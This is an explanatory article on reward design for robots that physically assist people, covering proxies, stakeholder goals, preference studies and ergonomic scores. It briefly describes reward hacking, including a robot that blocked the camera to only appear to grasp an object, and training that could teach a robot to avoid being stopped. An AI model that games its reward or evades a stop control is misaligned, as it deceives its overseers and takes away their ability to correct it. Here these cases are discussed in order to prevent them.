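# Reward design for robots that physically assist people

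## What a reward is, and which robots help people by touch

Physically assistive robots help people by touching them or by holding an object with them. For example, a robot may bring a spoon to the mouth of someone who cannot lift one, or take part of the weight of a panel on a factory floor. Many of these robots are trained or tuned to maximise a *reward function*, a rule that scores their behaviour. Reward design means choosing that rule. When the robot is in contact with a person, the rule has to account for speed, bodily strain, comfort and mental effort at once, and whatever it leaves out or measures badly is likely to get worse.

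Exoskeleton engineers tend to speak of minimising a cost. A cost is a reward with the sign flipped, so the same problems occur with both.

### Four kinds of robot

*Care arms* help people with everyday tasks they cannot manage alone, such as dressing. In *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the gripper starts out holding a garment by its shoulder opening, and the robot has to pull the sleeve up until the garment's shoulder line meets the person's shoulder. Timing matters in feeding because the person may be speaking when a spoonful arrives, so the system in *WAFFLE* (2025) uses wearable sensors to estimate when to offer each bite. *Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019) simulates six care tasks, including bathing, in which the robot wipes a washcloth along the arm of a person lying in bed.

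*Factory arms* share a workpiece with a worker. *Ergonomic human-robot collaboration in industry* (Lorenzini, Lagomarsino and colleagues, 2023) uses "collaboration" to mean a person and a robot working as a team toward a joint objective, as when the robot takes over part of the effort of handling a heavy load. In the carrying task that *DULA and DEBA* (2022) formalises, nobody fixes the object's path in advance. The person plans and leads, and the robot follows and bears weight. The system may suggest a better posture, which the person can ignore. *Integrating Ergonomics and Manipulability for Upper Limb Postural Optimization* (2025) looks for arm postures for two-handed carrying that are easy on the body and good for exerting force.

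*Exoskeletons* are robots that people wear. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Co-Adaptive Hip Exoskeleton Control* (Yuan, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) describes a 5.94 kg device whose two motors help swing the thighs during walking. The device is meant to lower the wearer's *metabolic cost*, the energy the body uses, which researchers usually estimate from breathing.

*Rehabilitation robots* guide a weakened limb through exercises, often after a stroke. Unlike a care arm, a rehabilitation robot fails if it does all the work, because the patient gets no practice. Arantes, Bressan and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of a novel real-time adaptive assist-as-needed controller*, describe *slacking*, in which users let the robot guide movements they could make themselves. *Model Predictive Control-Based Assist-as-Needed Strategy for Reducing Motor Slacking* (2026) divides the controllers for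 arm therapy into those that carry the limb along a predefined path and those that help only when the patient's performance drops below an acceptable level.

### What contact changes

A dressing robot's mistakes can hurt someone, unlike those of a program learning a board game. If the robot misjudges where an elbow is, it can pull cloth tight against the person's skin. Hao and colleagues point out that a slight change in elbow angle under the garment can snag the sleeve without the camera detecting it, so they added force sensing. They also ended any trial in which the force exceeded 18 newtons, slightly less than the weight of a 2 kg bag.

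The person being helped also moves, which can make the robot's task harder. Hao and colleagues first trained their dressing policy in a simulator where every arm stayed still, because the software could not stably simulate cloth on a moving arm. Real arm motion then put the robot in situations that its training had not covered. Movement can also help. When Erickson and colleagues let the simulated person move and cooperate, the best robot's success rate rose from 24% to 81% in bathing and from 26% to 89% in dressing. These gains may not fully carry over to real patients, who are not trained on the robot's reward as the simulated person was.

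People adapt to the robot. Yuan and colleagues measured a hip swing of 44 degrees in people walking without the exoskeleton and 60 degrees with its assistance, so the device was acting on a gait it had altered. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance*, name this two-way coupling as one of their field's four key challenges. People can also adapt in ways the designer doesn't want. *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury* (2009) describes a controller that learned how much force each stroke patient was failing to produce and supplied it, and the patients let it take over most of the work of lifting the arm.

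All of this matters more because designers can't run thousands of trials on people and correct as they go. Hao and colleagues limited each of their twelve participants to 22 dressing trials because their arms got tired. The participants were 21 to 39 years old, and for most trials they copied arm motions from a video, so the motions were only a substitute for the tremor or spasticity of an intended user. *WAFFLE* included 14 people without motor impairments for data collection and 15 more for a first evaluation, but only two people with impairments. An older feeding project, *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019), included more intended users, with tests on eight people who had difficulty feeding themselves and a trial in one user's home.

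### Reward, policy and optimiser

An invented case helps to keep the terms apart. A robot arm hands a heavy tool to a worker at a bench. The worker wants the tool soon, without a strained reach and without a fright. (Something close to this exists: in *Human-in-the-loop Robotic Manipulation Planning for Collaborative Assembly* (2019) a robot presents a board already turned the right way round, so that the worker need not bend forward and the shoulder works less.)

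Promptness, an easy reach and calm are the *criteria*, the goals the reward is meant to serve. None of them is already a number, so the designer picks a *proxy* for each, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. The proxy for promptness might be the number of seconds until the worker holds the tool. The reward function turns the proxies into a score. The *policy* is the rule the robot uses to choose its next action from what it senses, such as where the worker's hand is. The *optimiser* is the procedure that adjusts the policy, or a few of its settings, until the score stops improving.

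In *Assistive Gym* the loop runs ten times a second. The robot records what it senses, acts, and receives a reward that combines progress on the task with weighted penalties, for instance for fast motion of the gripper, for more than 10 newtons of force near the target, and for food or water spilled on the person. The optimiser looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total,

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

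where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount, is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The discount is easy to overlook. Yuan and colleagues set it to 0.99 with fifty decisions a second, so a reward two seconds away counts for a little over a third of the same reward now, and one ten seconds away for less than a hundredth. That does little harm in walking, where each stride resembles the last. It would be a poor choice for a worker whose shoulder aches at the end of a shift.

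### Three ways to use a reward

Most of the learning robots described here train in simulation, where mistakes waste only computing time. Erickson and colleagues gave each policy 50,000 simulated trials of 20 seconds. That adds up to more than eleven days of continuous contact, which no volunteer would agree to.

Yuan and colleagues trained their exoskeleton policy alongside a simulated walker with 304 muscle actuators, varying the walker's size, strength and gait. The reward mainly favoured low energy use in the hip muscles. Adding a bonus for mechanical power delivered in the direction of the wearer's motion gave worse results. On one simulated body, energy use in the leg muscles they analysed fell by 8.8% with the bonus and by 13.8% without it. Eight healthy adults then walked with the policy trained without the bonus, with no individual tuning. They used 18.3% less energy than when they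 wore the same device unpowered. They used 7.4% less on average than when they wore no device, but with eight people that difference was not statistically significant.

The reward is used only during training. The trained exoskeleton policy takes 18 numbers as input, covering hip angles, hip speeds and its own recent commands, and none of them measures energy. If a wearer responds differently from the simulated walkers, the device does not detect it.

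A simulator can also score things that a real robot cannot measure. The dressing simulator tracks the position of every piece of cloth. For their real-world trials, Hao and colleagues had to reconstruct the progress score from camera images. They used a vision-language model (a program that takes in both pictures and text) to pick which of two images showed a better-dressed arm, and combined its choices with the assumption that later images show more progress. They acknowledge that this assumption fails when the sleeve gets stuck.

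In *online choice*, the robot scores a few candidate actions or settings while it works and carries out the best one. The handover arm, for example, might compare several places to offer the tool. *Force-Constrained Visual Policy* (2023) combines a dressing policy with a model of the force on the person, and searches for actions that advance the sleeve without pressing too hard. Its human study included ten participants and 240 trials. The quality of the choice depends on how well the robot predicts the effects of each action. In a later simulation with moving arms, Hao and colleagues found that the force model made almost no difference. The sleeve covered 37% of the upper arm with it and 36% without it, compared with 64% for their own method.

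The remaining option is to *tune on the person*, which exoskeleton researchers call human-in-the-loop optimisation. The device tries a setting, instruments measure the wearer's response, and the optimiser proposes the next setting. *Comparing optimized exoskeleton assistance of the hip, knee, and ankle* (2021) scores settings only by the measured metabolic cost of walking. *Optimizing exoskeleton assistance to improve walking speed and energy economy* (2024) scores both self-chosen speed and energy use, in people aged 65 and over. In that study the settings changed every two minutes, and training and optimisation together took four hours, so each person could try at most 120 settings. Some groups get more trials by testing the same few people repeatedly. The three able-bodied participants in *Optimized hip-knee-ankle exoskeleton assistance reduces the metabolic cost of walking* (2021) each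 had more than 70 hours of experience with such experiments, so it is hard to know how well their results apply to first-time users.

Tuning a robot on a person allows fewer trials than tuning it in simulation, but the score comes from a real body. The score doesn't even need a formula, because the wearer can judge the assistance directly. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* (2026), eleven healthy people both chose and judged the settings, adjusting four parameters of a hip exoskeleton until they liked the result. They took about 11 minutes and tried about 30 settings each, and the timings they settled on differed by up to 22.5% of a stride.

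### Three ways for a handover to go wrong

Suppose the robot's arm stops short and the worker has to lunge for the tool. If the reward penalises long reaches, the robot correctly gets a low score. This robot is *incompetent*, meaning that it does badly by both the goal and the score. The arm-lifting task in *Assistive Gym* gives a simulated example. The best of four robots succeeded in 8% of trials. The robots often failed because they lifted the person's arm with the thin edge of the tool, and the reward penalised the pressure this caused.

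Suppose the designer scores the strain of the reach by the angle of the worker's shoulder. The robot learns to offer the tool low and far away, so the worker has to bend deeply from the waist to get it. The arm hangs down at an angle that scores well, but the bending hurts the worker's back. This is *reward hacking*, scoring well on the written reward while doing badly by the intended goal. It has also happened when people, rather than a formula, judged the robot. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a 2017 case in which people watched video clips and judged whether a robot was grasping an object. The robot put its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

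In another case, the arm delivers the tool promptly, gently and at a comfortable height, but sweeps a tray of parts off the bench on the way. This is a *side effect*, which is harm the robot causes to something its reward does not cover while pursuing what the reward does cover. Much of the present discussion of side effects goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which gives the hypothetical example of an office-cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.

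A useful test comes from the same paper's point that a wrong objective leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". More practice, better sensors or a stronger motor may fix the arm that stops short, but they will not save the tray, and they may well make the robot better at reaching the angle that hurts the worker's back. A reviewer who sees a bad handover should therefore check how it is scored before asking for more training.

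Real cases can be hard to classify as side effects or hacks. *Learning to Collaborate from Simulation for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2019) reports that policies trained to maximise reward often dressed the simulated person at high speed, which might be undesirable on a physical robot. This looks more like a side effect than a hack because the gown did go on, but a designer who had meant the reward to cover gentleness could fairly call it either.

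### Why nobody writes the whole goal down

Amodei and colleagues argue that a penalty for breaking vases would leave out many other disruptions, and that identifying and penalising every one may not be feasible. The same problem arises when a robot hands a tool to a worker. The worker would rather not receive it blade first, while standing on a ladder, or over an open gearbox, but people often don't think to mention such preferences until the robot violates them.

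Something similar shows up in published rewards. The seven penalties in *Assistive Gym* cover speed, several sorts of force and pressure, and spilled food, but not the number of times the robot touches the person. A robot that prods someone repeatedly, but lightly and slowly, might avoid most of these penalties. *Assistax* (2025), a later simulation benchmark for assistive robots, penalises each new contact after the first to discourage poking.

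*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) assumes that a hand-written reward rarely captures everything its designer wants, and treats it as a proxy for a true reward function that the person has but nobody can observe. This assumption is workable for an algorithm, but people may not have such a function. The eleven walkers who tuned their own exoskeletons knew what they liked once they felt it, but they needed about thirty attempts to find it, and it seems doubtful that any of them could have written it down beforehand.

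## Deciding whose interests and which goals go into the reward

No designer can write down the whole goal, but they can choose deliberately whose goals to include. A feeding robot affects more people than the person it feeds. It changes a caregiver's working day and a care home's costs, and a clinician may have to answer for it if someone chokes. If the designer never considers these people, the reward will still suit some of them better than others. This can happen even without my-side bias, because time is easy to measure and the reward therefore tends to favor whoever cares most about time.

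### Listing people before measures

The work goes roughly in this order:

1. List everyone whom the robot touches, or whose job or responsibilities it changes.
2. Write down what each of them wants from it.
3. Ask separately what each would object to.
4. Mark the wishes that conflict, including conflicts within one person.
5. Decide whether each wish becomes part of the score, a hard limit (a bound the robot may not cross whatever it would gain elsewhere), or a setting that somebody controls through the interface.

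*A Community-Centered Design Framework for Robot-Assisted Feeding Systems* (Bhattacharjee, 2019) describes something close to the first three steps. The research drew on five potential care recipients and five caregivers in an assisted-living community, and on interviews with fifteen experts, including occupational therapists and feeding specialists. In the resulting framework, feeding is a service within a community, so a robot that suits the eater but makes the caregiver's job impossible counts as a bad design.

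Here is an invented first draft for a feeding robot in a care home.

| Who | Wants | Would object to | Likely conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person being fed | To eat at their own pace and talk to others at the table | An arm that blocks their view, or a spoon that arrives mid-sentence | With the care home, over how long a meal takes |
| Caregiver | Free hands, a quick set-up | Having to watch the robot for the whole meal | With the person being fed, who may want company or may want to be left alone |
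| Care home, as employer | More meals served per hour, few incidents | Idle equipment, liability for an injury | With the caregiver, if saved time becomes a reason to cut staff |
| Clinician | Safe swallowing, enough food eaten, muscles kept in use | Large or hurried bites, help with movements the person can still make | With the person being fed, who may prefer the effortless way |

The last column is guesswork until the designer has talked to the people in it.

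To settle these conflicts, it seems better to decide first who controls which choices than to rely on weights, the numbers that set how much each criterion counts in a sum. The clinician might set the largest safe bite, and the person being fed might choose the pace. The care home's interest in short meals would then count only among the behaviours that those two decisions leave open. If the designer instead adds a score for short meals to a score for the eater's comfort, a large enough saving in time can outweigh any amount of discomfort, even though the care home gets the time and the eater is the one who is uncomfortable.

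Interests also differ at the workbench. The employer wants the robot to hand over a 3 kg tool quickly, the worker wants time to put down what they are already holding, and the company doctor is concerned about the worker's shoulder in ten years. Because the employer pays for the robot, cycle time can easily become the whole reward without anyone having argued for it.

### What users valued when researchers checked

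For a robot arm that fetches things, the obvious measures are how long the user waits and how many commands the user gives. *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012) compared these measures with user satisfaction. Ten people with spinal cord injuries used an arm for one to two hours a week over three weeks. Some steered the gripper themselves, and the others used an automatic mode. By the end, the two modes took about the same time and the automatic one needed significantly less effort, but satisfaction did not increase correspondingly.

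*On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, a 2010 conference report by Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, gives more detail on what seems to be the same trial. In automatic mode, the user clicked on an object in a camera picture and the arm moved to it and grasped it. On a questionnaire about the device's effect on users' lives, scored from −3 to +3, the manual group averaged 2.19 and the automatic group 2.00. I would not read that as a preference for manual control, because the gap is small compared with the spread within the automatic group (a standard deviation of 0.67) and the two groups were rating different experiences. Still, automatic mode greatly reduced effort with no visible gain in satisfaction. In exit interviews, users said they could benefit from the robot's autonomy but liked being in charge.

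The conference report describes the automatic mode as faster, and practice probably explains why this differs from the 2012 result. According to the *Clinical Activities* page of UCF's Assistive Robotics Lab, the manual group seems to have caught up over the three weeks. A test lasting one afternoon would have made automation look better than it did after three weeks.

The same page describes an earlier pilot with a different arm, in which speed would have been a misleading measure. Eight people with multiple sclerosis trained on five everyday tasks for six weeks. Afterwards they were no faster with the arm than without it, and the tasks felt no easier. But seven of them could use the television remote with the arm, which none could do without it.

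In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) compared levels of autonomy in a robot that feeds people. Ten people with mobility impairments, aged 28 to 57, ate pieces of fruit from the robot's fork. In the low-autonomy version, the person chose how the fork should pierce the fruit, how it should enter the mouth, and when it should approach. In each of three other versions, the robot made one of those choices, and the researchers staged errors in some trials. Ratings of control, effort and willingness to use the robot daily did not differ significantly between the versions, either for these participants or for eight more people with impairments who instead watched an actor on video.

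Ten people are too few to show that autonomy makes no difference. The researchers had also tuned the system so that any choice a participant made would work, which favored the version with the most choices. The differences between participants were clearer, with those who had more severe impairments giving significantly higher scores on these questions. One participant wanted to give a single command and have the robot decide everything else except the speed. Another was happy for the robot to act autonomously as long as it asked him what to do after a failure.

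Few people would want to control a robot arm entirely by themselves. One participant, who had used an arm with no autonomy, estimated that he would need 45 minutes to bring one piece of fruit to his mouth with it, while trials in the experiment averaged a minute and a half. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) cites earlier work in which users preferred more help on difficult tasks even though it gave them less control.

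Efficiency can also mean getting more food into the mouth per bite. *Balancing Efficiency and Comfort in Robot-Assisted Bite Transfer* (Belkhale, Gordon and colleagues, 2021) scored this with the cost $(V_f/V_i)^{1/3}$, where $V_i$ is the volume of the food before the bite and $V_f$ the volume left after it. Its comfort cost penalised the robot for moving outside a cone-shaped region in front of the mouth, more heavily above the mouth than below it. Six non-disabled people ate carrots that the robot delivered in four ways: with a fixed final position, for efficiency only, for comfort only, and for both.

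The efficiency-only method often got lower comfort ratings than the comfort-only method, but the comfort-only method often left the food where it would be hard to bite. Participants ranked the combined method significantly above each of the others. They also tended to draw back when the fork came from above and lean in when it came from below. Measuring travel time or path length would not have revealed this.

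*In-Mouth Robotic Bite Transfer with Visual and Haptic Sensing* (2022) points out that this comfort cost covers the approach to the mouth but not what happens inside it, where a robot may need large, jarring arm movements just to tilt the fork. Some of the discomfort may come from the utensil, which no reward can change. For *Kiri-Spoon* (2025), researchers first held a session at a residential home to find out what would make their new spoon comfortable. Occupational therapists and four residents with mobility limitations then compared the finished version with an ordinary spoon on a commercial feeding robot.

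### Goals that tend to go unstated

Erickson and colleagues call the penalties in *Assistive Gym* "human preference", but the designers chose them and fixed their weights. Each simulated person is randomly given a tremor, weak joints or a limited range of motion, but they all have the same wishes. None of the penalties covers a person's control over the pace, keeping their own abilities or being able to stop the robot, and the only one that relates to dignity is the penalty for spilled food.

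*Control over the pace* belongs in the interface. A designer who sets a fixed penalty on speed assumes that people want a slow arm, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues found no general preference for one. They compared a slow and a fast setting, with participants eating alone or in company. Participants leaned towards the fast setting when alone and, on safety, towards the slow one when in company, perhaps because they were talking and not watching the arm. Neither difference was statistically significant, but one participant asked for an easy way to change the speed, since everyone eats at a different rate. The designer can provide that, put a hard limit on speed near the face, and score only how well the robot keeps to the chosen pace.

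Timing each bite is harder because people don't want to press a button for every mouthful during a conversation. *NRI Collaborative Research Robot Assisted Feeding*, a project poster, reports that users preferred a learned timing strategy to both a fixed interval and waiting for an open mouth.

The person's ability to stop the robot has to be a hard limit. If ignoring a stop only lowers the reward, the robot can make up the loss by finishing the meal faster. Penalising the robot each time someone stops it is no better, since training may then favour behaviour that gives the person less chance to stop it.

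The limit is of little use if the person can't reach the control. Belkhale and colleagues put an emergency stop button next to each participant, which works for people who can use their hands. Two of the participants in the study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues had little or no neck movement and operated their devices by sipping and puffing. In that study, the robot stopped if it touched anything on its way to the face, and an operator sat close by to stop it if necessary, but there may be no operator at home. The voice interface required a whole sentence beginning with "Alexa", which a person can't say with a fork in their mouth. The designer therefore needs to find a signal that this particular person can give when they most need the robot to stop.

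*Keeping one's own abilities* can be part of the reward, since too much help can weaken them. The score could be, for example, the share of a movement that the person makes unaided. Because discounting reduces the weight of later effects, the designer would do better to score this from one session to the next than from second to second. The person and the clinician should decide whether to practise at all, since someone who wants help eating dinner may not want the meal to be physiotherapy too.

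*Dignity* is the hardest of the four. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' participants rated voice control higher when they ate alone and a screen interface higher when they ate with a caregiver, but individuals disagreed. One said the voice commands interrupted conversation, while another liked being able to say what he wanted and carry on talking. A third valued eating quietly with nobody around. A designer can count spills and interruptions, but a robot could do well on both and still feed someone in a way they find humiliating. The choice between speech and screen belongs in the interface, and anything the person says must never happen should become a hard limit. Other aspects of dignity have no proxy that deserves much trust.

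### Why not just ask the users?

Much of this would be unnecessary if users could tell designers what they want, and the evidence for asking them is fairly good. In *The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons*, Ingraham, Remy and Rouse (2022) studied twelve people new to the technology and twelve familiar with it, none of them disabled. Each walked in powered ankle exoskeletons while adjusting how hard the device pushed and when, without being told which settings they were changing.

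Exoskeleton wearers who chose their own settings took 105 seconds on average to settle on a preference. Preferred peak torque, the strength of the push, ranged from 7.9 to 19.4 newton-metres, and repeated choices had a standard deviation of only 1.7 newton-metres. Timing preferences were less clear-cut, with a standard deviation of 1.5% of a stride against a total range of about 5%. Experts often use height and weight to tune such devices, but the University of Michigan's *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings* (2022) reports that neither affected what people preferred. Letting the wearer choose here captured preferences that those measurements would have missed.

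In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016) had 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, adjust how much a robot arm helped them. The researchers deliberately left the cost function unspecified, and every participant still settled on a level of assistance.

But these people, like the eleven walkers who tuned their own hip exoskeletons, were choosing by feel rather than stating a preference in advance. In *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) say that users' preferences are difficult to describe in precise mathematical language, so they have wearers compare two settings at a time. The resulting settings cut energy use by 14.5% to 15.4% compared with unassisted walking, so the settings people prefer can also benefit them. This doesn't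 show that preferred settings always will, or that they save the most energy.

People's preferences also change with time and setting. Newcomers in the ankle study came to prefer a stronger push as the experiment went on, and people who knew the technology wanted more push than the newcomers did. A designer who asked newcomers only on the first day would have set the device too weak for later use. In the feeding study, preferences about voice control depended on who else was at the table.

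People can't report things they never notice. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues delayed the fork by five seconds after the participant's mouth opened, no participant perceived an error. A designer who penalised every second of that delay would have been optimising something that made no difference to them. The participants said they would accept errors in about 30% of attempts to pick up food and 25% of attempts to deliver it, but they were guessing about meals they had not yet eaten.

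The choice of participants also affects whose interests are counted. Kim and colleagues admitted only people who scored at least 22 on a standard test of mental status, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues admitted only people who could use both the voice and the screen interface. These conditions are reasonable for an experiment, but they exclude people who can't speak clearly or follow a questionnaire. The exoskeleton survey by Liu and colleagues, which covers work published up to October 2026, mostly concerns walking assistance for healthy adults. In *Are Preferences Useful for Better Assistance?* (2021), a study of feeding, shoe-fitting and dressing, researchers asked able users whether they saw benefits for dependent users.

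When the person being fed can't answer, a caregiver can often tell the designer a lot about that person's preferences. The caregiver also has their own interests, which the table lists separately, so the designer should record who gave each answer.

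## Turning posture, effort and contact force into numbers

A robot's effect on a worker's shoulder may not be clear for ten years, which is too long to wait during training. The designer needs a proxy that can be measured during training and tends to rise with later injury. Many projects take one from the worksheets that ergonomists fill in while they watch people work.

The two most common worksheets are RULA (Rapid Upper Limb Assessment, 1993) and REBA (Rapid Entire Body Assessment, 2000). RULA concentrates on the upper body and gives a score from 1 to 7, while REBA covers the whole body and gives a score from 1 to 15. An *ergonomic score* is any such number that rates the strain of a posture or load, with higher numbers meaning more strain.

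### Scoring one reach

Suppose the worker takes the 3 kg tool from the robot while leaning forward. REBA scores each body part by the range its angle falls in.

| Body part | Posture | Band | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trunk | Leaning 25° forward | 20–60° | 3 |
| Neck | Bent 10° forward | 0–20° | 1 |
| Legs | Standing on both feet | Weight on both legs | 1 |
| Upper arm | Raised 50° from the trunk | 45–90° | 3 |
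| Forearm | Elbow bent only 30° | Under 60° | 2 |
| Wrist | Bent 20° | Over 15° | 2 |

The ergonomist then combines the points:

1. A lookup table turns the trunk, neck and leg points into a 2. Loads under 5 kg add nothing, so Score A is 2.
2. A second table turns the upper arm, forearm and wrist points into a 5. A good handle adds nothing, so Score B is 5.
3. A third table, Table C, turns an A of 2 and a B of 5 into a 4.
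4. Activity points come last: one for holding a body part still for over a minute, one for repeating small movements more than four times a minute, and one for rapid, large changes of posture. A single short reach earns none of them.

The final score is 4, the bottom of REBA's medium-risk band. REBA scores a 3 kg load the same as an empty hand, so using it here effectively leaves out the tool's weight. RULA adds at least one point for loads of 2 kg or more. The activity points are also easy to miss, because a robot that scores each camera frame separately can't measure how long the worker has held a posture or how often it has recurred.

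### Steps, and ways to smooth them

If this worker also twists to one side, the trunk points rise from 3 to 4 and Score A from 2 to 3, but Table C still gives a 4. *Ergonomic Optimization in Worker-Robot Bimanual Object Handover* (Amani and Akhavian, 2024) reports such a case. Participants twisted in one condition but not in the other, and their REBA scores were the same despite what the paper calls a significant difference in comfort and strain. A robot rewarded on the final score would lose no reward by offering the tool off to one side.

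The bands cause the same trouble. Leaning 25° and leaning 55° both give 3 trunk points, so the robot could bring the tool much closer without improving the score. Many optimisers follow the slope of the score, but this score is flat except for sudden jumps between bands. Learning by trial and error doesn't need a slope, but it does need some attempts to score better than others. Of about 3.4 million handover positions that Amani and Akhavian considered, only 0.004%, or roughly 136, reached the lowest posture score.

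Steps in the score also magnify small measurement errors. In *Ergonomically Intelligent Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Yazdani, Sabbagh Novin and colleagues (2021) estimated a person's posture solely from the movement of the robot they were interacting with, with a median deviation of 5° from motion capture. An error of that size doesn't change the score of a worker leaning 30°, but it can add a point at 58°.

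One remedy is to train a neural network to imitate the worksheet. The network learns to predict the score from joint angles. Because its output varies smoothly, an optimiser can find the small change in posture that would lower the score fastest. DULA imitates RULA, and DEBA imitates REBA. Yazdani and colleagues report 99.73% accuracy for DULA, and the later paper on both models reports more than 99%. NeuroErgo also imitates REBA. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration*, say it predicts scores better but give no figure.

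These percentages measure how closely the network matches the worksheet, not how well it predicts injury. They also don't show whether the network's slope is accurate, even though the slope is the reason for using the network. Between two steps, the worksheet has no slope to compare against, so the optimiser follows whatever curve the network produces there.

Designers can also smooth the bands by hand. *Integrating Ergonomics and Manipulability for Upper Limb Postural Optimization* replaces each REBA band for the shoulder with a straight line. As printed, though, the formula still jumps from 1.125 to 2 at 45°. It also ends the first band at 40°, whereas the standard worksheet ends it at 20°. These may be misprints, but plotting the score from 0° to 180° before training would reveal either one.

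### Distance from the joint's limits

A simpler score needs no worksheet. It takes the distance from the joint's angle $q$ to the nearer end of its range, doubles it, and divides by the full range:

$$g(q)=\frac{2\,\min(q-q_{\min},\;q_{\max}-q)}{q_{\max}-q_{\min}}$$

Here a higher score is better, with 1 in the middle of the range and 0 at either limit. An elbow that can bend from 0° to 150° and is held at 30°, as in the reach above, scores $2\times30/150=0.4$.

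The formula doesn't account for load, duration or pain. The elbow scores 0.4 whether the hand is empty or holding a 10 kg bag, and whether the posture lasts a second or an hour. *A Human-Sensitive Controller* (Martins, Cerqueira and colleagues, 2025) models a worker with a stiff elbow that hurts below 30° and above 115°. This elbow scores 0.41 at 31°, where it doesn't hurt, and 0.47 at 115°, where it does, so the robot would choose the painful angle. Using the person's pain-free range as the limits would fix that.

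Martins and colleagues take the shoulder's range as −60° to 180°, so the midpoint is an arm raised to 60°. The joint-range score therefore rates that raised arm as perfect and an arm hanging at the side as 0.5. REBA, where more points mean greater risk, gives the raised arm 3 points and the hanging arm 1. Because a joint doesn't always rest at the middle of its range, the joint-range score works better for keeping people away from their joint limits than for choosing a posture.

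### Torque, fatigue, breath and contact

Other measures deal with the effort itself.

| Measure | What it is based on | Time needed | Main sources of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint torque | Posture and load, or electrical signals from muscles | A fraction of a second | Unknown load, wrong joint angle, shifting electrodes |
| Fatigue model | Muscle activity or torque added up over time | Minutes of work | Capacity that differs between people and days |
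| Metabolic cost | Oxygen and carbon dioxide in the breath | About two minutes or more per setting | Breath-to-breath noise, slow response of the body |
| Contact force | A sensor in the robot's wrist or covering | Thousandths of a second | The gripper's own weight and motion, contact that bypasses the sensor |

*Joint torque* is the turning effort at a joint, and it restores the weight that REBA dropped. Suppose the tool is 0.6 m from the worker's shoulder, along a line 50° out from the vertical. Holding it still takes

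$$\tau=mgL\sin\theta=3\times9.81\times0.6\times\sin50^\circ\approx13.5\ \text{N·m}$$

at the shoulder, before counting the weight of the arm. If the robot brings the tool in to 20°, the figure drops to about 6. A 5-degree error in the angle, as in the posture estimates by Yazdani and colleagues, changes the answer by about 7%. Being wrong about the weight does more damage, since a 4 kg tool that the robot takes for 3 kg adds a third.

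A robot can estimate joint torque from muscle signals without knowing the load. Chari, Dokhan and colleagues (2026), in *A Feature Extraction Pipeline for Enhancing Lightweight Neural Networks*, predict elbow and shoulder torque from eight channels of electrical activity recorded on the skin, a method intended for rehabilitation exoskeletons. The raw signals are also useful for measuring effort that torque alone would underrate, because a nervous worker may tense opposing muscles at once, which tires the arm while the torques largely cancel.

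*Fatigue models* usually estimate tiredness from past effort because no sensor reads it directly. A simple version treats the muscle as a container that fills:

$$\frac{dF}{dt}=(1-F)\,\frac{a}{C}$$

where $F$ runs from 0 (fresh) to 1 (exhausted), $a$ is muscle activity as a fraction of the person's maximum, and $C$ is the muscle's capacity. A second equation lets $F$ fall during rest. With an activity of 0.2 and a capacity of 60 seconds, both invented, $F$ reaches 0.18 after one minute and 0.63 after five. REBA would score the two moments almost identically. The weak point is $C$, which the designer has to calibrate for each muscle and person, typically by having them hold a known effort until they tire. If it's off by a factor of two, so is the predicted time to any given level of fatigue.

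*Metabolic cost*, by contrast, is measured directly from the whole body, but slowly. The wearer breathes into a mask, and a standard formula counts about 16.6 joules for each millilitre of oxygen used plus about 4.5 for each millilitre of carbon dioxide produced. Oxygen use lags behind effort, with a time constant of roughly 40 seconds in walking, so a change of setting shows about 95% of its effect after two minutes, which fits the two-minute settings in the walking study with older adults. Measurements also vary a lot from breath to breath, and halving that random error takes about four times as much data. The method is therefore too slow for a three-second handover, and because it measures the whole body, it can't be used to tell whether one shoulder is doing all the work.

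*Contact force* is the quickest of the four to measure. A good wrist sensor can resolve a newton or less once the controller has subtracted the forces due to the gripper's weight and acceleration, and safety standards already set force limits for different parts of the body. However, the pressure on the skin also depends on the contact area. Ten newtons produce 10 kilopascals when spread over 10 square centimetres, but 200 kilopascals over half a square centimetre. The arm-lifting robots in *Assistive Gym* concentrated force in this way by pushing with the thin edge of the tool. A wrist sensor also measures only forces that pass through the wrist, so it misses a forearm link pressing on the person's shoulder.

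### What happened when robots used these scores

Amani and Akhavian used REBA to choose where a robot should offer a box that a construction worker takes with both hands. They trained the learner in a virtual environment built with a game engine, where a digital worker reached for the box in each position. Because Table C gives many different postures the same score, they used a posture score $E$ from an earlier stage of the REBA calculation and set the reward to $1/E^2$ plus a term for symmetry. Lowering $E$ from 5 to 4 increases the $1/E^2$ term by about three times as much as lowering it from 7 to 6, which encourages the learner to keep improving the posture near the optimum.

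The symmetry term is printed as $X_{LE}+(X_{RE}-X_{LE})$, where $X_{LE}$ and $X_{RE}$ are the sideways positions of the left and right grippers, so it simplifies to the position of the right gripper. The intended quantity was probably the midpoint, but even that would reward symmetry only if the formula penalised its distance from the worker's centre line.

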